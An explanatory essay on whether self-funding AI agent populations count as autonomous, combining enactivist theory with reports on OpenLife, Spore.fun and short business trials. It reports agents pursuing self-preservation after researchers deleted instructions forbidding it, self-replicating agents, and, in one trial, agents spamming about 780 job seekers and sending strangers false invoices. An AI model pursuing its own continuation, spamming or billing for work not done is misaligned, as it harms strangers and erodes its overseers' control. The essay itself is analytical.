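# Dependence on operator-run infrastructure and the autonomy of AI collectives

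## What is the objection to calling a self-funding population of AI agents autonomous?

The standard objection to calling a self-funding population of AI agents autonomous is that people supply the hardware, the electricity and the customers, and could stop at any time. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to plan and to act through software tools over many steps. An agent population is a group of agents that run side by side and interact. Developers have begun to build agents that try to earn money and spend it on the computing that keeps them running. Some researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to build lifelike systems in artificial media, see these agents as the beginnings of an autonomy like that of organisms.

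*Much Ado About Autonomy* (from the newsletter robotwave, 2026) breaks an agent down into a language model, a loop that calls the model and acts on its output, tools such as databases and web services, a memory that persists between calls, and credentials in a human's name that are used to pay for all of it. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains that a language model on its own keeps no trace of what it has processed and does nothing until it receives a prompt. Engineers therefore add notes that the model can write and reread, prompts that make it split a goal into steps, rounds of self-correction, tools, and exchanges with other agents.

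All of this takes compute (processor time, memory and storage), which comes from operators. An operator is any person or organisation that runs something the agents need, such as a data centre, a service that charges for model calls, or a payment platform. In the earning loop, the agents' work brings in income, which buys the compute they need to keep working. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the break-even condition as E[R] ≥ C, meaning that expected revenue over a chosen period must at least equal the running cost. R is revenue, and C includes model calls, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts.

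In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) put six agents on the open internet, where, roughly, each call debits the agent's budget and an agent whose budget runs out counts as dead. None earned enough to keep going, and an allowance from the researchers now sustains all six. The objection would apply even to a population that earned enough to pay all its bills.

### Three senses of "autonomous"

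In the technology industry, "autonomous" mostly means working unsupervised. robotwave calls this loose autonomy, in which people choose the objective and the agent carries it out on its own. In 1999 the Remote Agent software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe worked out its own spacecraft commands and rebooted a unit that appeared to have failed, without help from the ground, but engineers in California had set the mission. Nobody in this dispute denies that AI agents can be autonomous in this way.

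In a more demanding sense, autonomy is self-government, which means that an agent forms its own objectives and acts on its own authority. Philosophers of action usually require more. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) describes their position as requiring reasoning, awareness of one's motives and the ability to evaluate them, which is why most of these philosophers reserve autonomy for human beings.

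The remaining sense of autonomy, self-maintenance, comes from biology. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) adopt the philosopher Alvaro Moreno's formulation that "a system is autonomous if it actively maintains its identity". A bacterium does this when it rebuilds its own membrane. The idea is central to enactivism, a school in philosophy and cognitive science that draws on living systems to understand minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* article contrasts organisms, whose processes enable one another in a closed network (operational closure), with heteronomous machines, which run only on instructions from outside. From here on, "autonomy" without a qualifier has this enactivist meaning.

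The dispute concerns two kinds of autonomy, self-government and self-maintenance. Enactivists see a close link between them, because a system that has to keep itself going acquires standards by which some things are good for it and others bad. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces a single line of development from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. But a system can have one kind without the other. A patient on a ventilator cannot keep her own body going, yet she may run her affairs and overrule her doctors. A bacterium maintains itself but does not deliberate. So an argument that a system lacks one kind of autonomy may not show that it lacks the other.

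### Three conditions on agency

Much of the debate relies on a test from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009). They compared definitions of an agent from AI, robotics and biology, which roughly share the idea of a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. From this they drew three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient.

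*Individuality* requires that a system mark itself off from its surroundings through its own activity. A cell does this by making and repairing the membrane that bounds it. Gas in a container does not, because the walls hold it together.

*Interactional asymmetry* requires a system to be an active source of its interactions with its environment and able to change the conditions of those interactions. When a mother cat pulls her kitten close, the kitten benefits from the warmth, but the mother does the regulating. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings, which Barandiaran and colleagues count as action. So getting power from outside doesn't by itself show that a system does nothing itself.

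*Normativity* requires that the system regulate its interactions by its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail by them. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they are not actions because the person does not regulate them by any norm.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions because it produces itself, changes course, and runs down if it fails to feed.

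Under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, dependence alone does not rule out autonomy, because every agent relies on conditions that in turn rely on its environment, and no self-defined identity arises in isolation. But the definition excludes any system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as a program that optimises a function somebody else has fixed. Barandiaran and Almendros found that language models fail the test on individuality, because their existence and upkeep rely on human intervention, and on normativity, because engineers set the measure of error. The result on asymmetry was mixed, since the additions that turn a model into an agent let it write some of its own prompts. They conclude that language models are automatic, meaning that they run without intervention, but not autonomous. However, they assessed only the model and its extensions, and a population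 that pays for its own upkeep is a harder case.

### The argument in four steps

In biology, Soto and Sonnenschein have published a form of the objection, arguing that an AI system could not maintain itself, reproduce or make its own hardware, and that any agency it appears to show belongs to the people who made it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents their own financial infrastructure on blockchains, but it similarly warns that agents which depend on human intermediaries "remain tools rather than participants". The trade site EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on "Sovereign AI" as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* quotes a developer making the kind of claim that provokes the objection, announcing "the first AI that earns its existence". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied to the developer that this was wrong.

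Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The agent population persists only while operators supply it with compute, electricity and access to markets.
2. The operators can stop supplying it at will.
3. Whatever persists at another's discretion neither governs itself nor maintains itself.
4. So the population is not autonomous.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims, and they fit existing systems. Having money does not obviously change this, since, as Qu and colleagues point out, a host can shut down an agent whatever its balance. Almost all the philosophical difficulty is in step 3, which contains two separate claims: that something others supply, and could stop supplying, does not maintain itself, and that it does not govern itself. Steps 1 and 2 establish neither claim. They leave open how much of the work of staying in existence the population does with what it receives, and being able to shut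 a population down is different from being able to direct what it does.

### Supply, revocation and control

Critics who press the objection tend to conflate three charges. The supply charge is that others provide what the population needs to exist. The revocation charge is that identifiable people can choose to take those things away. The control charge is that people outside the population determine what the agents do. Steps 1 and 2 state the first two charges. No premise states the control charge, although the conclusion about self-government seems to depend on it.

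Relying on outside resources, having someone decide whether to supply them, and receiving instructions are separate conditions, and each can hold without the others. A wild plant, for example, lives on sunlight that it does not produce, but nobody decides whether to supply the light or gives the plant instructions.

A newspaper that lives on its own sales in a country where the government licenses the press is an example of revocation alone. The government can close the paper at any time by withdrawing its licence, but it provides none of the paper's money, newsprint or staff and dictates none of its articles. Because the paper needs the licence, the government does provide one condition of its existence, though this amounts to little more than choosing not to close it. A complaint about the government's role would therefore be a complaint about its power to close the paper.

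People can also control a system that doesn't depend on them, though this is rarer. Suppose a solar-powered satellite has lost its radio receiver but goes on executing the commands its engineers loaded years ago. Nobody supplies it any more and nobody can switch it off, but those commands still determine every transmission it makes.

All three charges have some basis in OpenLife. On supply, the researchers' allowance keeps the agents running. On revocation, humans meter the resources and can halt any agent. On control, the evidence is mixed. The default instructions in OpenClaw, the open-source software under OpenLife, described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and forbade it to pursue self-preservation. In late April 2026 the researchers deleted those lines and described the agent instead as artificial life that lives in the real world. The number of messages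 the agents sent unprompted then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues made other changes during the run and say they cannot cleanly separate emergent behaviour from the new framing. If the rewording did cause the rise, a good part of what looks like self-direction came from the operators' text. But people did not direct the agents' day-to-day behaviour after setting the starting instructions, and the agents rewrite the files that describe who they are and how they should act, which the software loads each time an agent wakes.

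The charges also call for different remedies. A population that owned its servers would weaken the supply charge, but its owners' old instructions might still govern it. A contract that no supplier could cancel would answer the revocation charge but not the supply charge. Even if the operators never gave another instruction, they could still shut the population down.

### Why it matters that the candidate is a population

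Everything so far could apply to a single agent. The disputed claim is about a group, which changes what critics must show to support each objection.

Scholars disagree about whether a group can be an agent at all. Barandiaran and colleagues do not settle the question. Tomczyk argues that some human groups meet their three conditions, because the members' communication creates the norms that bind them. People in a queue, for example, follow a rule that they keep in force together. She also reports the strongest objection, which comes from the systems theorist John Mingers. A group does not produce its members the way a cell produces its parts, and people can leave a group or belong to several at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had tried to avoid this problem by treating acts of communication, rather than people, as the parts of a social system. Mingers replied that this does not explain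 how communications arise from the people who make them.

The same difficulty applies to agent populations. Companies outside the group trained the models behind the OpenLife agents. Tomczyk's favourable verdict also does not carry over directly, because she holds that human groups meet the conditions on norms and asymmetry through their living members, and she sets wholly artificial systems aside.

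But if a population can be a candidate for autonomy, help that comes from outside a member may still come from inside the group. If one agent cannot pay for its compute and another pays for it, the first agent has not maintained itself, but the group may have. Tomczyk cites a parallel point by Fred Cummins about the kitten, that if an observer takes the feline family as the system, the source of the warmth lies within it. Similarly, an agent that takes orders from another member is under control, but the population need not be. Neither point answers the objection when the help or orders come from an operator outside the group, unless one redraws the boundary to include the operator. The candidate for autonomy is then a mixed system of people and programs, not the population of agents whose autonomy the objection denies.

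Revocation changes most when we move from one agent to a population, because halting one agent does not halt the rest. The power to stop any one agent is therefore weaker than the power to stop them all. But if the agents share a supplier, one decision by that supplier can affect them all at once. In OpenLife, two agents run on Anthropic's Claude, two on Google's Gemini, one on OpenAI's GPT and one on a model that the team hosts locally. If Anthropic withdrew its service, two agents would need a new model and four could carry on. All six, however, depend on an allowance from the same researchers. Masumori and colleagues report no case in which one supplier stopped all six, but the researchers could cut off the whole population's income by ending the allowance.

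## Have any agent populations paid for their own computing?

The clearest case of agents paying for their own compute is Spore.fun, an experiment launched in December 2024. Its agents got their money from people speculating in tokens that the agents issued, and by May 2025 only one agent was still running. The OpenLife agents looked for paying customers and took in $5 in about twelve weeks. Several trials later in 2026 gave stronger models real money to do business with. These models also lost money, though most of the trials lasted only a few days.

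### What an agent has to earn

The break-even condition from Qu and colleagues requires an agent's expected revenue to cover all its running costs, from inference (running the model itself) to the waste from failed attempts. Failures therefore both reduce an agent's revenue and add to its costs. An agent can also lose money on a job it completes if the job takes too many model calls. Costs vary a great deal between systems. Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax M2.5, which its developer says costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, so an agent using it around the clock would need roughly $24 a day to run the model.

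Because the condition is about averages, an agent can meet it and still run out of money. Suppose an agent spends $15 a day and earns $600 about once a month. It comes out ahead over a year, but if it starts with $200, it will probably run out before its first payment. Qu and colleagues therefore have the agent keep reserves. They also point out that the agent could cover its costs through a narrow speciality or occasional good periods.

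Human labour does not appear among the costs, so an agent's accounts look no worse if a developer spends an unpaid evening repairing it. Qu and colleagues address this by requiring a "self-sovereign agent" to sustain itself without people continually taking part in its operation, which means an agent could break even and still not meet their definition.

Qu and colleagues use the break-even point to mark the second of four levels of independence. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, compute and means of payment. At Level 2, an agent controls its own money, can buy services with it and breaks even, but still runs on one particular host or account. At Level 3, it can also copy itself onto rented machines, so that a line of copies can continue when a single installation ends. At Level 4, it can revise its own strategies and code, test the changes, and keep working when prices or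 platform rules change. Even at Level 4, the agents they analyse pursue goals set by a developer, such as survival or revenue, and do not rewrite them. The levels therefore measure independence from a sponsor, and an agent could reach Level 4 without governing itself.

Qu and colleagues describe three ways a population of agents could hold its money. Each copy might keep its own wallet, all the copies might share a wallet that the developer set up, or each might keep a wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer. With a shared wallet, one profitable agent could pay for several that lose money, so the population could break even although most of its members do not. But the developer could also empty that wallet. Qu and colleagues expect the second and third arrangements to appear first, because developers profit from them.

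### OpenLife

By this measure the OpenLife agents are at Level 1, since the researchers supply their accounts and nearly all their money. The record of the first agent, sami, begins in late March 2026, and Masumori and colleagues follow the group through mid-June. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and a locally hosted Gemma 4. The researchers gave them no task beyond keeping themselves going, and each started with a fixed balance of $600.

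The software around each model wakes the agent at intervals and gives it a memory of linked statements about its past. Background processes suggest actions, review the results of earlier ones and track the budget. This machinery costs money even when an agent does nothing useful. At first the software woke sami every five minutes, day and night. Each waking cost a few cents, and most of the daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval, and later let the agents set it themselves.

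Earning income was harder. The agents posted in bulk and got little response, and one reader dismissed the posts as "slop". Platforms blocked their attempts to charge for things, and logins failed. One agent exposed a marketplace for odd jobs as a scam, and the group flagged it to warn the others. The agents then began writing pieces that only they could write and looking for platforms that suited them better. When the researchers mapped sami's memory after about ten weeks, one of its main clusters was labeled "Monetization Dead Ends".

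Because no agent was earning enough to support itself, the researchers began paying the allowance of $15 a day on 9 May. Around day 79, sami collected its essays in a short book, *Living AI: 20 Essays*, and put it on sale. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first money an OpenLife agent had earned outside tasks the researchers assigned. The sale equaled a third of one day's allowance, an amount Masumori and colleagues call negligible.

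Throughout, the researchers metered resources, kept the power to halt any agent, opened accounts, repaired failures and installed changes that the agents asked for. A seventh agent, kei, which was not trying to support itself, also changed the code under human oversight. The agents' budgets counted none of this labour, so they understate the costs against which the $5 should be compared.

The rewriting of the agents' instructions in late April also affects how to interpret the earnings. The original instructions told each agent not to pursue "resource acquisition", yet sami was supposed to earn its living under them for about its first month. The allowance began on 9 May, so the agents had only about two weeks with the new instructions and no subsidy, which is very little time to build up an income. The new wording may even have led them to spend the money faster, since they became much more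 active after the change and activity requires paid model calls.

The cause of the book sale is also unknown. The sale happened about seven weeks after the rewrite, and in the meantime the researchers had added or improved several of the background processes. The agents could also find out that they were part of an artificial-life project, and some discussed it. Masumori and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment.

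Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. The internal reason is that the software was not yet good enough at sustained, self-directed work. They found that a model that can competently solve a problem it is given is much worse at finding problems to solve that would help it survive. The external reason is that agents have almost no way to earn money on the internet. Websites require phone numbers and use puzzles designed to keep software out, so an agent cannot get an identity or a wallet on its own. They think the internal obstacle shrank as they improved the software, while the external one remained.

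A single $5 sale cannot show which reason matters more. Agents that someone has already equipped with bank accounts and payment services should do much better if access is the main obstacle, but not if the main obstacle is finding something that people will pay for.

### Spore.fun

Blockchains avoid part of the access problem, because a program can hold a cryptocurrency wallet without proof of identity. Three of the OpenLife researchers had tried this earlier with a program that copies itself and is meant to earn enough to cover its own costs on the Ethereum blockchain. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) reports that the system worked on a test network in 2022. Test-network coins have no market value, so the run could not show whether anyone would pay such a program.

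Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network built Spore.fun as a contest with real money in which agents had to raise funds and reproduce, or die. Hu and Rong (2025) studied it in *Spore in the Wild*. They collected the original agent's posts on the social network X between January and April 2025, traced transactions on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the developers.

Each new agent starts by issuing a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token that people buy mostly as a joke or a bet. It then posts on X to attract attention. Money from the token goes into the agent's treasury and covers the rent on the machines where the agent runs. If the token reaches a valuation of $500,000, the agent may reproduce. The software copies the parent's settings, randomly changes some of them, such as how often it posts or how it words its prompts, and starts a child with its own wallet and token. An agent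 that doesn't reach the target within a set time, for example fourteen days, destroys itself, and any remaining money goes to a common treasury.

A token's market value is the price of one token multiplied by the total supply, which differs from the money the agent can spend. In May 2025 the original agent's token had a market value of $1.1 million, while the agent's wallet held about $114,000.

Hu and Rong found that the funding and reproduction worked as designed. The second generation had two agents, the third six, the fourth four and the fifth one. But by 18 May 2025 all thirteen descendants had gone, and only the original agent was alive. It was solvent, and $114,000 would have paid OpenLife's daily allowance for about twenty years.

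Whether these agents earned their compute depends partly on whether attracting attention counts as work. The first two children, Adam and Eve, attracted large sums almost as soon as their tokens went on sale, before they had had time to do much. Their buyers were betting on the price. Hu and Rong conclude that public excitement could affect an agent's early prospects more than anything in its design. But the original agent did a great deal to attract attention, writing 17,214 posts in the months they studied, nearly all of them replies to other accounts. If that counts as work, the agent earned its compute, because its posts drew in buyers whose money paid for more posts.

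The reply has some merit, but this sort of income is precarious. People who buy a meme coin usually hope to resell it at a higher price, so the income stops when new buyers stop arriving, whereas customers who find a service useful have a reason to pay again. Qu and colleagues make the related criticism that most agents of this kind are fragile because they depend on a single source of income, typically the sale of meme coins. Hu and Rong also do not compare the agents' income with their running costs, so their figures cannot show whether the surviving agent met the break-even condition each month or was relying on early gains.

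The experiment also needed more human help than its rules suggest. Traders known as snipers watched the parents' public wallets and bought up the first supply of each child's token as soon as it appeared. This left little for ordinary buyers and ruined the first round of launches. The developers wrote a patch that spread the money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one least affected by snipers. Ordinary buyers complained, so a later version tested candidates in random phases and announced a token only once the buying looked genuine. Hu and Rong consider these patches crucial to the later generations' survival. The developers also kept a switch that could shut down any agent.

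People who hold a parent's token also vote on proposals that set the characteristics and purpose of its offspring, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). Adam and Eve started from identical code, but Adam posted that he wanted no human-interaction features in his children, while Eve welcomed proposals from the community. Hu and Rong attribute this difference to the two agents' different memories and to chance in the model's output, rather than to a conscious decision.

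### Trials with newer models

Newer models have since overtaken those that OpenLife used. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two models as the leaders on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group. OpenLife's shortfall therefore does not show what current models can earn. There were a handful of trials later in 2026, but each tested separate agents or businesses over a short period, not a lasting population.

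Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours. It had its own computer, an email address, $350, unlimited model calls and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. The agent made several sound changes to the app but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 to 66 users and brought in no new revenue. The total loss was $447, but the agent's cash fell by only about $100, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of the model.

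Bottleneck Labs then tested seven leading models at once in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), giving each agent a computer, $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they earned nothing, spent about $360 on purchases and ran up around $2,800 in model calls. The calls cost about $130 per agent per day, nearly nine times the OpenLife allowance, even though almost all of the agents chose to sleep most of the time. Sleeping saved on inference but kept them from selling anything, and one agent slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

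Some of the agents that stayed awake acted harmfully. One running on the model Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. Another, running on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs voided them. If some of those strangers had paid, the agent would have come closer to breaking even, so an agent that covers its costs may not have done anything people wanted.

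The most recent trial bears directly on the two explanations for OpenLife's shortfall. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the research company Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each on 30 November 2026. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a payment service, web hosting and email, and the agents could create others to help. The rules banned human help and unsolicited sales messages. All 15 businesses lost money, even though the agents started with much of what Masumori and colleagues say agents are denied on the internet.

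Some of the businesses found customers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists four sales each for Santa Picked Up, which lost $177, and Rescheck Desk, which lost $134. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503. A few sales to strangers within days is better than one book in twelve weeks, so either the newer models or the better access seems to have helped. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 per business, but it made no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and over such a short period a business can rank well by spending very little.

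The trial lasted only three days, and most new businesses do not make a profit even in their first week. A business that loses $134 while finding its first four customers might be doing quite well. But the trial does show that access to banking and payments was not enough to make these agents profitable quickly.

A longer trial has the opposite weakness, because its agent still depends on its owner for access. *Week 2 of an AI-run business* (Tally, 2026) is a progress report by an AI agent that has $100 and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue. After two weeks it had earned and spent nothing. Two people had started to buy something but left without paying. The agent could not pursue two of the products it had considered because its owner never opened the accounts they required. Both of Masumori and colleagues' reasons seem to apply here, since the agent had few buyers for what it could sell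 and could not offer some of the things it wanted to.

### Paid work that someone else has found

An agent could do freelance work instead of inventing a business, and the evidence there is more encouraging. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 projects that professionals had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The typical project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good.

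When the test came out in 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The best published score later reached 4.17%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The top score on Scale Labs' current leaderboard is 21.25%, from Claude Opus 5.5, which is more than eight times the best score at launch. GPT-6 Astra has 20.83% and Fable 5.1 has 17.92%.

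The index does not measure profit, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If clients paid the full human price for every project that Fable 5 completed well enough and nothing for the rest, its 15.8% success rate would bring in roughly $100 per attempt at the average project price of about $630. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, a limit it chose so that most projects would finish without reaching it. Expected revenue and cost are therefore of the same order, and the agent might make or lose money.

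This calculation may be too optimistic. It assumes that the agent succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, and the expected revenue from a typical $200 project is only about $32. It also assumes that clients would keep hiring a freelancer whose work they rejected more than four times out of five. Most importantly, the index leaves out projects that need direct contact with clients, and the agent receives every project ready-made. The agents in the business trials struggled to find customers, and a high score on the index would not show that they had improved at this.

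However, success rates differ widely between kinds of work. The first round of successes came mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. An agent that accepted only the kinds of job it does well would succeed much more often than one that took everything, and Qu and colleagues think such a narrow speciality could be enough. But the agent would have to know which jobs it does well, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. It got better results by adding a second agent to check each piece as a demanding client would. A population could divide the work this way, with some members doing jobs and others deciding what was good enough to sell, but every check would add to the inference bill.

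## How do enactivists separate being open to an environment from being governed by it?

To separate being open to an environment from being governed by it, enactivists look at how a system's processes depend on one another. Sugar, water and heat constantly cross a bacterium's boundary, but they only feed its self-maintenance and do not organise it. The idea goes back to Francisco Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979).

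### Self-law and external law

Varela took autonomy literally, as "self-law", and contrasted it with allonomy, or "external law", which he equated with control. Whitaker's *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* (2003) collects the passages. Later enactivists usually call the opposite of autonomy heteronomy. Immanuel Kant used that word differently, to describe a will that takes its principles from a source other than its own reason, such as a desire.

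Varela defined an autonomous system as a network of processes that depend on each other to arise and continue, and that together make the system a recognisable unit in the space where they exist. He treated autonomy as a wider category than autopoiesis, the self-production of living cells, because an autopoietic system must also make its own components. Nervous systems and immune networks could therefore count as autonomous. Di Paolo and Thompson (2014), in *The Enactive Approach*, add that he hinted at communication networks and conversations as candidates.

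A control description lists a system's inputs, its outputs and the rule that connects them, but leaves out the network. Evan Thompson's example of a heteronomous system is a cash machine. A customer inserts a card and types a number, the bank approves the request, and the machine counts out the notes. The bank chose the function from inputs to outputs, and an engineer could use that function to describe everything the machine is for.

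A cell also responds to what reaches it, but enactivists call outside events perturbations, meaning disturbances whose effect depends on the cell's own organisation. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, gives the example of a bacterium swimming up a sucrose gradient. Sucrose has the same chemical properties whether or not anything eats it, but it becomes food only because the bacterium's metabolism can use it to sustain itself. Varela concludes that organisms are "autonomous, not heteronomously directed".

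In the passages that Whitaker quotes, Varela treats the two kinds of description as complementary, and the choice between them depends on what the observer needs. For example, a brewer can describe yeast as a component that turns sugar into alcohol, while a microbiologist can describe it as a population of cells that maintain themselves. Both descriptions are right, so using a system for our own ends does not show that it lacks autonomy in Varela's sense.

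A brewer decides how warm the yeast is, when it feeds and when it dies, but the cells still maintain themselves. Showing that a system maintains itself therefore doesn't settle whether it is controlled from outside.

### Drawing the network

Di Paolo and Thompson turned Varela's definition into a procedure. An investigator interferes with one process and watches the others. If another process changes but continues, the relation between the two is contextual, and if it stops, the relation is enabling. For example, turning the dial on a thermostat changes the temperature at which a room settles, whereas unplugging the air conditioning ends temperature regulation.

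The investigator then draws an arrow for each enabling relation and leaves out the contextual ones. A network is operationally closed when every process in it has an arrow coming from another process in the network and an arrow going to another process in the network. Both arrows may connect to the same other process.

A much simplified cell needs only four arrows:

- Nutrients → metabolism. Without raw materials, the reactions stop.
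- Membrane → metabolism. Without a membrane, the catalysts drift apart and the reactions slow down or stop.
- Metabolism → membrane. The reactions make the parts that repair the membrane.
- Metabolism → waste. The reactions release products that the cell does not use.

The membrane and the metabolism form a closed network because an arrow runs from each to the other. The arrow from the nutrients comes from outside this network, and none runs back to them. The network is still closed, because the definition requires only that each member have the necessary arrows inside the network, and an extra arrow from outside does not remove those. If the nutrients run out, the metabolism stops, the membrane decays and the cell dies. The network therefore depends on nutrients even though it is closed. Di Paolo and Thompson make the same point about plants and sunlight.

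An outside process does break closure when it replaces a link between the system's own processes. Suppose a technician replaces the cell's membrane with an artificial one. If the metabolism still needs the membrane but no longer makes or repairs it, the cell has lost its closure, even if it takes in less from its surroundings than an ordinary cell and lives longer. So how much a system takes from outside is a poor measure of its autonomy.

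My symbolic version of the condition is slightly too permissive if "closed" has to mean a single system. Suppose a caterpillar eats a plant. Each has its own internal loop, and an arrow runs from the plant to the caterpillar. Every process in the combined set has the arrows it needs, so the pair counts as one closed network even though the caterpillar does nothing for the plant. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) treats closure in terms of cycles, which are paths of arrows that return to their starting point. No cycle runs through both the plant and the caterpillar, so this approach treats them as separate.

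Openness can even make closure possible. Varela, Maturana and Uribe showed this in 1974 with a simulation in which substrate particles and a few catalysts moved at random on a grid. The catalysts turned substrate into units that could link into chains, and the links decayed over time. Occasionally a chain closed into a loop. Substrate passed through the loop easily, but the units rarely did and the catalysts never did. Units made inside the loop therefore tended to stay there, where they could replace decayed links. A loop that kept substrate out would soon have run out of material to repair itself.

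### Precariousness

Closure alone admits some trivial cases. In a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that update by fixed rules, a cell may stay in its resting state only because its neighbours stay in theirs. The resting states then form a closed network, although nothing in it is at risk of running down.

Di Paolo and Thompson therefore also require precariousness. A process is precarious if it stops when the rest of the network no longer supports it, whatever outside support remains. If a laboratory device could hold a cell's catalysts together after the membrane had gone, the device alone would keep the metabolism going, so the metabolism would not be precarious. Sugar is a different kind of support, because no amount of it will keep a burst cell metabolising.

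Precariousness is enactivists' best answer to the objection that dependence on outside supply undermines autonomy, at least for organisms. Outside supply counts against a system's autonomy if it would keep the parts going without the system's own activity, but not merely because the system would fail without it. Di Paolo and Thompson claim only that an autonomous system sustains itself partly through its own processes, and they say that it also needs energy, matter and relations with the outside world.

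### Needful freedom

The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose work inspired many enactivists, argued that dependence is part of what makes an organism free. Unlike a stone, which consists of the same matter from one day to the next, an organism keeps replacing its matter and remains the same organism, so it does not depend on any particular matter. But it has this freedom only while it keeps finding new matter, so it can never stop needing some. Jonas called this "needful freedom". An organism that needed nothing would not be freer in his sense, because it would have stopped metabolising and would persist only as a stone does.

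*Life, Agency, and Multispecies Freedom* (2025) uses Jonas's idea to argue against understanding freedom as independence. It holds that more complex forms of freedom bring more interdependence and vulnerability. If so, having many needs is not evidence that a system lacks autonomy.

Openness to an environment is no evidence of autonomy either. A candle flame keeps its shape while fresh wax vapour and oxygen replace what it has burned. Its processes also seem to form a closed and precarious network, since heat vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning gives off heat. If the flame goes out, all of this stops. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* lists candles, tornadoes and the water cycle among the non-living systems whose processes form a closed loop. Calling a bacterium autonomous but not a candle therefore requires a further condition.

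### Closure of constraints

Many theorists add a condition about constraints, the structures that channel matter and energy. A constraint shapes a process but stays the same while the process runs, as a pipe does when it directs water. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up, because it comes out of the reaction unchanged. Over time, however, enzymes break down, and the cell has to make new ones with the help of other enzymes. The cell must also keep rebuilding its membrane, a constraint that limits what can diffuse in and out.

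*Life as Plasmas* (2026) traces the idea to the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who in 2000 described a cycle of work and constraints. Energy does useful work only when constraints channel it, and in a cell some of that work rebuilds the constraints. Montévil and Mossio (2015) and Moreno and Mossio (2015) developed this into closure of constraints. Roughly, a set of constraints is closed if each one depends on another in the set for its production or upkeep and helps to produce or maintain another. Energy and matter flow through such a system, which itself produces the structures that direct them.

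*A Matter of Time* (2026) bases autonomy on closure under "material openness", not on isolation. *What makes biological organisation teleological?* argues that a system determines itself only if it constrains itself, so a circular process is not enough. In the water cycle, for example, evaporation leads to rain and rain refills the sea, but the cycle does not produce the sunlight and gravity that drive it, and it wears down the mountains that steer it.

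A candle flame lacks closure for a similar reason. The wick and wax determine where and how fast it burns, and the flame uses them up without repairing them. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since the flame also creates an updraught that draws in fresh air and so helps shape its own burning. But it has nothing like a cell's network of parts that make and repair one another. *Life as Plasmas* describes the move to closure as the step "from a flame to a cell".

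Theorists disagree about how much of what a system needs must come from inside it. The biologist Robert Rosen (1991) required an organism to be "closed to efficient causation", meaning that it must itself produce every efficient cause it needs. An efficient cause is, roughly, whatever makes something, as opposed to the material it is made from. *A Matter of Time* treats this requirement as equivalent to closure of constraints. The two seem to differ, however, when a system has a closed set of constraints and also relies on one from outside, such as a crack in a rock that keeps a colony of bacteria from washing away. Closure of constraints allows for this, because the crack does not remove any of the dependencies among each cell's own parts. Rosen's wording could rule it out if the crack counts as an efficient cause that the bacteria need.

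The difference hardly matters for food, which both versions allow an organism to take from outside. It matters more for agents that buy compute, because a server channels electricity but isn't used up with it.

### Does closure give a system a point of view?

Enactivists also say that closure gives a system its standards of good and bad, and so a point of view. Villalobos and Ward (2015) argue in *Living Systems* that closure cannot do this.

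Enactivists begin with the loop between sensing and moving. What an animal senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses. This loop runs through the environment, which makes the environment one link among others. The loop has no beginning, end or direction, so nothing about it makes the environment the part that the rest is directed at. Villalobos and Ward suggest that people see an animal as directed at its environment because they watch it from within that part of the loop.

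An enactivist could answer that an organism's body makes it selective. The bacterium responds to sucrose and ignores most of what surrounds it. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle is selective too. Its flame needs oxygen but not argon, and nobody concludes that the candle values oxygen. They allow that closure and selectivity together might be enough, but think enactivists still have to explain why.

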